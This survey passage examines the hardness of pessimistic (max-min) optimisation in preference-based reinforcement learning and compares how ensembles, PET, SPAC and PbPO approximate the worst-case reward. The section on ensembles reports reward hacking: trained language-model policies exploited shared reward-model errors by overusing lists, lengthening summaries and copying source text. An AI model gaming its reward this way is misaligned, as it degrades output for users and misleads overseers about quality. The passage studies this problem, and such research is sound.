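Minimizing worst-case regret can also be harder than finding a max-min policy when transitions are uncertain. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) explains that value iteration finds the max-min policy if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that computing the lowest worst-case regret is NP-hard under the same kind of uncertainty.

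### Why optimism is harder than pessimism

An optimistic learner judges a policy by the most favourable reward in the confidence set. For linear rewards and an ellipsoid, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* writes the optimistic learner's problem as

max over π of [ θ̂ · φ(π) + β ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ]

Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, π′ is a comparison policy, and the norm is the inverse-covariance norm from the ellipsoid formula. For a pessimistic learner, the formula has a minus sign in front of β.

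The norm is convex in the visit frequencies, so the optimistic learner maximizes a convex function and the pessimistic learner maximizes a concave one. In the earlier two-feature example, the optimistic values of P and Q are 1.1 and 2.4, which average 1.75, but an even mixture of P and Q has a lower optimistic value of 1.70. The pessimistic values are 0.9 and 0, which average 0.45, and the mixture has a higher pessimistic value of 0.50.

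Some deterministic policy always maximizes a convex function of the frequencies, but there can be exponentially many deterministic policies, and a local search can stop at one that is not the best. The paper relies on a general theorem about convex maximization, and on work by Efroni and colleagues on small decision processes with known transitions, for the NP-hardness mentioned earlier. It doesn't give its own reduction for preference learning.

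The paper avoids the problem by drawing a reward at random from a widened confidence set and training a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The random reward is at least as optimistic as the most favourable reward in the original set at least about 9 per cent of the time, which is frequent enough for a learner that keeps collecting data. A pessimistic learner with a fixed data set can't use this method, because a single random reward does not give a reliable lower bound.

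### When the adversary's options depend on the choice

In the robust bandits of Kosoy and Pathak, the learner chooses an option and an adversary chooses from a set of outcomes that depends on that option. In one of their NP-hard variants, an option assigns a number xᵢ between −1 and 1 to each vertex of a graph with m edges. Its worst-case reward is

−√( 1 − (1/16m²) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² )

where the sum runs over the edges. This formula is easy to compute, but the best option divides the vertices into two groups, marked 1 and −1, with as many edges as possible between the groups. Finding this division is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT.

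For a triangle, the options (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1) each have a worst case of about −0.97, but the option halfway between them, (0, 0, 0), has a worst case of −1. This cannot happen with a fixed set of rewards, where a mixture of two policies never has a lower worst case than both of them.

In another variant, the adversary has only one permitted outcome for each option, so there is no inner search. Finding the best option is still NP-hard because doing so gives the size of a graph's largest clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which the best option is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but efficient learning is impossible unless NP = RP. Like the result of Brukhim and colleagues, this shows that an efficient planner does not always give an efficient learner.

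In offline reinforcement learning, the version space of value functions also depends on the policy, so the concavity argument does not apply there either. PSPI's policy updates avoid this difficulty because its guarantee doesn't require the exact max-min policy.

### OLIVE and joint optimization

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) proves a hardness result that assumes good training subroutines. It studies learners exploring environments with complex observations, such as images, and a small number of hidden states. At the time, OLIVE was the only algorithm known to need only polynomially many samples when transitions between hidden states are random.

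In each round, OLIVE chooses a value function g and a policy π together, by solving

max over g and π of the average of g(x) over starting observations

subject to | average over Dᵢ of k · 1{a = π(x)} · (g(x) − r − g(x′)) | ≤ φ for every data set Dᵢ

Each record contains an observation x, a random action a, a reward r and the next observation x′. The indicator 1{a = π(x)} keeps only records whose action matches the policy, and the factor k, the number of actions, compensates for the discarded records. The constraints require the average Bellman error to be at most φ on every data set collected so far. OLIVE then tries the policy. If the policy earns about as much as g predicted, OLIVE stops. Otherwise it collects a new data set and adds a constraint.

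Dann and colleagues prove that this optimization is NP-hard even in a tabular process, where the learner observes the state directly and can store a separate value and action for each state. The result holds even with exact averages and φ = 0.

The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula. Each variable has two final states, "true" and "false", one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Earlier data show only that the two values add up to 1. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each way to satisfy the clause. Each action leads with equal probability to one of the three final states that match its truth values. From the start state, a "solve" action leads to the state of a random clause.

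OLIVE looks for the highest starting value consistent with the data. A starting value of 1 requires every clause to have a value of 1, so the action chosen at each clause must lead to three final states that are all worth 1. The two states of a variable cannot both be worth 1, so the choices at different clauses must agree. A starting value of 1 is therefore possible only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Dann and colleagues show that these constraints can arise in an actual run of OLIVE if it breaks ties unfavourably.

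They then consider three oracles, all of which run in polynomial time in the tabular case:

- **Classification** finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a set of examples. With a table, a computer adds up the costs of each action in each state and picks the cheapest.
- **Regression** finds the value function with the smallest squared error, which is the average label in each state.
- **Linear programming** optimizes a linear function of the values under linear constraints. With a table, this is an ordinary linear program with one unknown per state.

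If OLIVE could run with polynomially many calls to these oracles and polynomially many other steps, then in a tabular process we could replace each call with the corresponding polynomial-time algorithm and solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. OLIVE therefore has no efficient implementation with these oracles unless P = NP. The same argument applies if we add any other oracle that runs in polynomial time on tabular processes.

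If the policy π is fixed, the indicator in each constraint is a known number, so the constraint is linear in g. In the tabular case, finding the lowest or highest starting value is then a linear program. The theorem therefore does not show that finding the worst value function for a fixed policy is hard. In the 3-SAT construction, fixing the policy determines which final states each clause leads to, so the linear program only assigns values to those states.

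Dann and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to optimizing over policies and values jointly. Their algorithm, VALOR, separates the two. It uses the linear-programming oracle to find the highest and lowest values that the remaining functions give to a state, and explores further only if these two values differ. VALOR is efficient with its oracles, but its guarantee requires deterministic transitions between hidden states.

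### Training two networks against each other

If the policy is a neural network, its value is no longer concave in the unknowns, because the visit frequencies depend nonlinearly on the network's weights. Ordinary training with a single reward has the same problem. Training the policy and the reward against each other can also fail to converge, even in a simple convex-concave problem.

For example, suppose the reward player chooses x to minimize xy and the policy player chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, reaching about 145 times its initial value after 1,000 steps. On bounded convex-concave problems, the average of the players' choices over time gets close to a solution if the steps are small enough. PSPI similarly returns a mixture of its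 policies rather than the last one.

For general nonconvex min-max problems, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding even an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain much by making a small change, is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, although this is a different assumption from P ≠ NP. The paper also proves that methods using only function values and gradients can need exponentially many evaluations. In contrast, gradient descent can find an approximate stationary point of a single smooth function in polynomially many steps.

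Their proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices, but a preference learner's version space is the same for every policy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2025) removes this limitation by proving PPAD-hardness when each player chooses freely from a cube. Both results concern general smooth functions, so they don't establish hardness for the functions that arise from reward models and language models.

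These results also do not assume a perfect inner solver, which would leave the learner with only one function to maximize, the policy's worst-case value. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) show in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that a gradient method with such a solver can reach an approximate stationary point in polynomially many steps. That point may not be the best policy, but ordinary policy training has no general guarantee of finding it either.

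### Searching through possible responses

The linear program for small problems has an unknown for every state and action. In text generation, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. A computer cannot list them all, so it needs another way to find good responses.

Choosing the policy can be hard even with one known reward. The only good responses could be those that give a satisfying assignment for a formula, as in Qin and Zhang's result on choosing actions. The max-min problem may require a similar search each time the worst reward changes.

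A pretrained language model can make the search much easier if it already gives good responses a reasonable probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a learner that can draw samples from a base model and whose policies have log-probabilities that are linear in known features, apart from a normalizing constant. The paper measures coverage by dividing the probability a near-optimal policy gives its responses by the probability the base model gives them. If the base model gives the best response one time in a million, this ratio is about a million.

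They prove that this ratio limits how fast any algorithm in their framework can run, even when a small number of reward labels would be enough to identify a good policy. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that is efficient when the base model has good coverage. The algorithm draws extra samples when generating responses, instead of relying only on changes to the model's weights. Under standard complexity assumptions, training methods that must return a policy of the same simple form cannot match its guarantees in polynomial time.

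Under further assumptions, they show that a learner can search token by token, so its running time depends on the coverage of individual tokens. Suppose the best response has 100 tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The whole response then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but the coverage ratio for each token is only 2.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study learners that explore and receive new rewards, whereas the cautious learner here has only fixed comparisons. It may have less need to find rare responses. If the compared responses come from the base model, the comparisons usually provide little information about responses that the base model almost never gives. The worst-case value of those rare responses is then likely to be low, so a cautious learner that never finds them loses little by its own standard.

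## What do practical methods compute instead, and how far is it from the worst case?

Practical methods for neural reward models examine only some of the rewards that fit the comparisons, so they can miss the worst one and overestimate the worst-case value. When this happens, they are less cautious than the max-min objective requires, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Guaranteeing a lower bound requires minimizing over a larger set that contains the whole version space, which usually makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

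### Bounds from above and below

For a fixed policy, let S be any collection of rewards inside the version space V, and let T be any set that contains V. Then

lowest value in T ≤ lowest value in V ≤ lowest value in S

Each reward that a search finds in V therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. The policy could do at least that badly, and it might do even worse under another reward in V. FREEHAND's guarantee requires a lower bound, a value that the policy's real advantage is unlikely to fall below.

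In the one-weight model from earlier, the true worst case is −1.1. The fitted weight of 1 gives an upper bound of 1, and gradient descent from there lowers the bound to 0.9. To get a lower bound, we can make the problem convex by allowing the gap between A and B to be at least w² instead of exactly w². The comparisons still limit the gap to 1.21, so w cannot be below −1.1, and the relaxed problem's answer is exact here. Relaxation can also give a bound far from the true value. In the earlier example with three rewards, allowing mixtures gave 0.25 when the true value was 0.6.

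For large networks, the available lower bounds depend on strong assumptions. Miao et al. and Liu et al. assume the reward is linear in fixed features, and their bounds can fail if the true reward is not.

An upper bound on the worst case also depends on how well the reward fits the comparisons. Most practical methods use a fixed penalty instead of a slack, so they may return a reward outside the intended version space. An engineer can check this afterwards by computing the reward's excess loss in one pass over the comparisons. The policy's value under that reward is an upper bound on its worst-case value for any slack at least as large as the excess loss.

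### The lowest score in an ensemble

The simplest substitute is an ensemble. An engineer trains several reward models with different random seeds or different parts of the data, scores each response with all of them, and keeps the lowest score. This takes one training run per model and one evaluation per model for each response.

The reward models' scores must first be made comparable, because each model can add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt and still fit the preference data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues do this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

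For a single response, the models' lowest score is an upper bound on the worst case if all the models fit the preference data well enough. For a policy with many responses, the usual procedure gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Taking the minimum separately for each response can make the result too low, and it can be too high if the models don't include the worst reward consistent with the data.

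When rewards are linear, the lowest estimate from a small ensemble can be far above the worst case. Suppose comparisons far outnumber features, and each model learns from a resampled copy of the data. The models' estimates of a policy's value then have a standard deviation s around the estimate from the original data. On average, the lowest of five estimates is about 1.2s below the original estimate, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5s below. In the ellipsoid approximation, the worst case is √(2ζ) · s below, where ζ is the slack. This is about 2s for the textbook slack of 1.92, which suits one policy chosen in advance, and about 65s for the slack of about 2,100 that covers 4,096 unknown weights at once.

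An ensemble can still protect a learner without coming close to the worst reward. If ten estimates had independent errors, and each was equally likely to be above or below the true reward, the lowest would be too high only one time in 1,024. The ensemble method of Barla and colleagues takes a minimum of this kind.

The argument fails when the models share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. But it notes that models fine-tuned from the same base can have correlated errors, which an ensemble does not remove.

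Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using ensembles of five T5 reward models to choose the best of several summaries. A larger T5 model judged the results. With the largest of these reward models, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3 per cent when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90 per cent when their pretraining seeds differed. Taking the minimum generally worked less well than the alternatives, although with smaller reward models it did slightly better than averaging on this task.

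The researchers then trained policies against the ensembles' average scores and found five kinds of reward hacking. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the policies' answers after training. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every member of an ensemble favoured these changes, so taking the minimum score instead of the average would not have prevented them.

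These failures are the most direct evidence of a gap between the ensemble's minimum and the worst case for reward models. If the true reward is in V and scores a response below every member of the ensemble, the worst case is at least that far below the ensemble's minimum. The experiments do not show the size of the gap, because nobody knows the true reward.

### Fine-tuning one reward model against a policy

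Instead of training many models and hoping that one is pessimistic, an engineer can train one model to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. It starts from the fitted reward model and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, sample 64 responses from a base language model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
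2. Sample another response from a reference policy.
3. Change the reward model's weights slightly to lower the first response's score relative to the second's, while keeping the prediction loss on the recorded comparisons low.

The first step avoids training a second network. No other way of choosing among the same 64 responses would score higher under the current reward. After one pass over the data, the engineer freezes the reward model and trains a policy on it.

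PET gives an upper bound on the worst-case value, because gradient descent from the fitted reward may stop before it reaches the worst reward consistent with the data. Xu and colleagues argue that PET's solution is the most pessimistic reward among those that fit at least as well. This is correct for a fixed policy if the search finds the global minimum. They also report that the fine-tuned model predicts the comparisons as well as the original, and take this as a sign that it is the most pessimistic such model. But this result shows only that the model still fits, since a search that never moved from the original reward would give the same result.

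Training the final policy on one fixed reward can also produce a poor policy, even if the search is perfect. In the earlier example with two features, the best cautious policy answers Q about 2 per cent of the time and P otherwise. The worst reward for that policy gives P and Q the same score, about 0.90. Training only on this reward therefore doesn't favor the mixture over always answering Q, which has a worst case of 0.

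### Combining the reward model with the policy

SPAC, the method that Ji and colleagues propose, updates the reward and the policy in turn. In its theoretical version, which resembles PSPI from offline reinforcement learning, each round first finds the reward f that minimizes

(average f of the policy's responses − average f of the reference responses) + λ × prediction loss

It then multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(f(x, y)/η) and rescales. A language model has far too many possible responses to do this directly. But the update can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the old and new policies:

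f(x, y) = η log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) + (a term that depends only on x)

The last term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the objective leaves a single loss for the new policy's weights, so SPAC needs no separate reward model.

The proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum. Gradient training of a large language model does not guarantee this, so the reward implied by each update gives only an upper bound on the worst case for the policy before that update.

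The experiments also change the objective. In the theory, λ grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, which is about 141 for the 20,000 used in each round. Ji and colleagues found such large weights numerically unstable and set λ to 1. To compensate, they passed the first part of the objective through a smooth function that weakens the pressure to lower scores that are already low. This pressure is constant in the original objective, but the function reduces it to half when the policy's response and the reference have equal scores, and to about 5 per cent when the policy's response scores 3 points lower. Lowering a response's score much further therefore changes the objective little, even if the data would allow it. As with ATAC, the proof does not cover the version tested.

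### Alternating updates with new comparisons

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) starts from the same max-min objective and version space as FREEHAND, but collects new comparisons during training. Jia calls the constrained problem "generally intractable" for flexible models such as neural networks. The practical algorithm, PbPO, replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty and alternates between two kinds of gradient step. One updates the policy to raise its reward, and the other updates the reward function to lower the policy's reward relative to a reference while still fitting the comparisons well.

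The theorems cover linear rewards and assume an exact solution to the constrained problem. The experiments train only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so for a fixed policy, the search over rewards is convex. With enough steps, the search can find the penalized worst reward within this restricted class. The resulting value is only an upper bound on the worst case for a reward model whose other layers can also change, because changing them could produce a worse reward that fits the data equally well.

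### A soft minimum

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* replaces the set of rewards with a probability distribution. For each response, it computes a soft minimum:

−τ log(average of e^(−r/τ))

The average is over the distribution, which could give equal probability to each member of an ensemble. A large τ gives a result close to the ordinary average, and a very small τ gives one close to the lowest reward. The formula comes from a game in which an adversary may shift probability towards low rewards but is penalized for departing from the original distribution.

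The soft minimum is a different target from the worst case because it depends on how probable the bad rewards are. A terrible reward in V barely affects it if that reward's probability is tiny and τ is not very small. The soft minimum is never below the lowest reward in the distribution, so if the distribution covers only rewards in V, it is an upper bound on the worst case for a single response. For a whole policy, the average of soft minimums can be above or below the worst case, for the same reason that the average of separate minimums can.

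For a Gaussian distribution, the soft minimum is the pessimistic reward given earlier, μ − σ²/(2τ). Applying this formula to an ensemble can give a value below every member. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1:

| τ | Average | Soft minimum | Gaussian formula | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.60 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | −0.60 | −1.80 | −1 |

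The Gaussian formula is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound. Small ensembles add another error because they often miss rare low rewards. If 5 per cent of the distribution consists of very low rewards, five independent draws miss all of them 77 per cent of the time. The paper proves that finite-sample estimates of the soft minimum are too high on average. It also notes that with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent, even for a Gaussian distribution. It proposes the formula to unify existing methods and does not test it by training policies.

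### What better policies show

The experiments with PET, SPAC and PbPO compare the final policies with those of baselines. The baselines include PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model; and SPIN, which trains a model to favour supplied answers over its own.

| Method | Model | Measure | Starting policy | Best baseline | Cautious method |
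|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | Pythia-1B | Win rate against human summaries | 25.6% | 40.2% (PPO) | 40.8% |
| SPAC | Mistral-7B | Average of six benchmarks | 60.1 | 62.7 (SPIN) | 64.5 |
| PbPO | LLaMA2-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 48.4 | 50.8 (online DPO) | 57.6 |
| PbPO | Qwen2-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 63.6 | 67.6 (online PPO) | 72.4 |

Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training with PET's reward model gave a win rate of 40.8 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent with the original reward model. PET therefore removed many of the overratings that a policy could exploit. But ordinary PPO with the usual penalty reached 40.2 per cent, so PET's advantage over standard practice was small on this measure. In direct comparisons judged by a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, PET's summaries beat PPO's 57.2 per cent of the time and DPO's 51.2 per cent,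 averaged over two random seeds.

Xu and colleagues compared PET with DPO on a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. They knew the true reward because the same model labelled the comparisons and scored the results. PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds and DPO averaged 95.0. The reported scores measure only how positive the responses were, although the experiment could also have tested whether PET's reward for the policy's responses was below the true reward.

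SPAC's training data was UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. SPAC produced a more capable model than the baselines on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics, though the results come from one random seed. The benchmarks do not test whether SPAC avoided overrated responses.

PbPO's gains are larger, but not all of them come from pessimism. It also collected 32 new comparisons in each of 300 rounds, using a separate policy to find informative ones. Jia found that replacing the max-min step with ordinary reward training made the results significantly worse, so the adversarial reward contributed. The penalty weight on the fit to the data mattered less, since weights of 0.04 and 0.1 gave similar accuracy although they allow different amounts of pessimism.

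The quality of the final policy does not show how close a method came to the worst case. A learner can benefit from finding a few bad rewards without finding the worst one, and more caution can make a policy worse, as when using the minimum of an ensemble did worse than using its average.

### Measurements from classification

Researchers who study classifiers have measured the gap more directly through predictive multiplicity, which is how differently almost equally accurate models can treat the same person. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists several model classes for which it is possible to enumerate all the good models, including sparse decision trees and sparse scoring systems. For neural networks, the available methods can only search for or sample good models.

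Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, solved the problem exactly for linear classifiers. Given a baseline classifier, they search for another that disagrees with it on as many people as possible while making at most a chosen number of additional errors. This is the inner minimization, except that it minimizes agreement with the baseline instead of a policy's value. Counting errors makes the problem nonconvex even for linear classifiers, so they used an integer programming solver, which divides the search space into parts and rules out those that cannot contain a better answer. The solver maintains an upper and a lower bound on the largest possible disagreement. The answer is exact when the bounds meet, and if time runs out first, the gap between them shows how far the best classifier found could be from the optimum.

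On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a classifier only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one could change the predictions for just over 17 per cent of people. When the search was run separately for each person, some classifier within the same limit could change the prediction for 44 per cent. A learner that treats each person separately can therefore overstate the worst case, here by more than a factor of two.

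In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) compared retraining with adversarial search for neural networks. For retraining, they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. For adversarial search, they adjusted a trained network's weights to raise the score of one class on one test example, stopping when the loss exceeded a limit, and did this for every class and example. They then measured how much the models disagreed on each example, on a scale from 1 (all models give the same prediction) to the number of classes (for every class, some model assigns the example to it with certainty).

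Adversarial search found more disagreement than appeared among the 100 retrained networks on data about income, reoffending, students' mathematics scores and small photographs. For the first three tasks, which have two classes, it needed only two searches per person. Hsu and Calmon warn that it may still underestimate the disagreement, because it also examines only some of the good models. Retraining therefore missed some of the disagreement, but the comparison doesn't show how much, if any, the adversarial search missed.

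*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* turns this into a test that doesn't need the true answer. If two methods use the same accuracy limit, the one that finds more disagreement has explored the set better. Engineers could compare searches for the worst reward the same way. Among searches that keep the excess loss within the same slack, the one that finds the reward with the lowest value for the policy is closest to the worst case.

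No published study appears to have measured the gap for a neural reward model, either against an exact solution or by comparing searches in this way. The classification results suggest that the gap could be large, because reward ensembles usually have far fewer than 100 models and policies move towards responses on which reward models disagree more. A first measurement would take fairly little compute for a reward model with frozen features. Researchers could compute the exact worst reward for a policy with a convex solver, then check how much of the difference between the fitted and worst values was found by an ensemble or a few steps of adversarial training.
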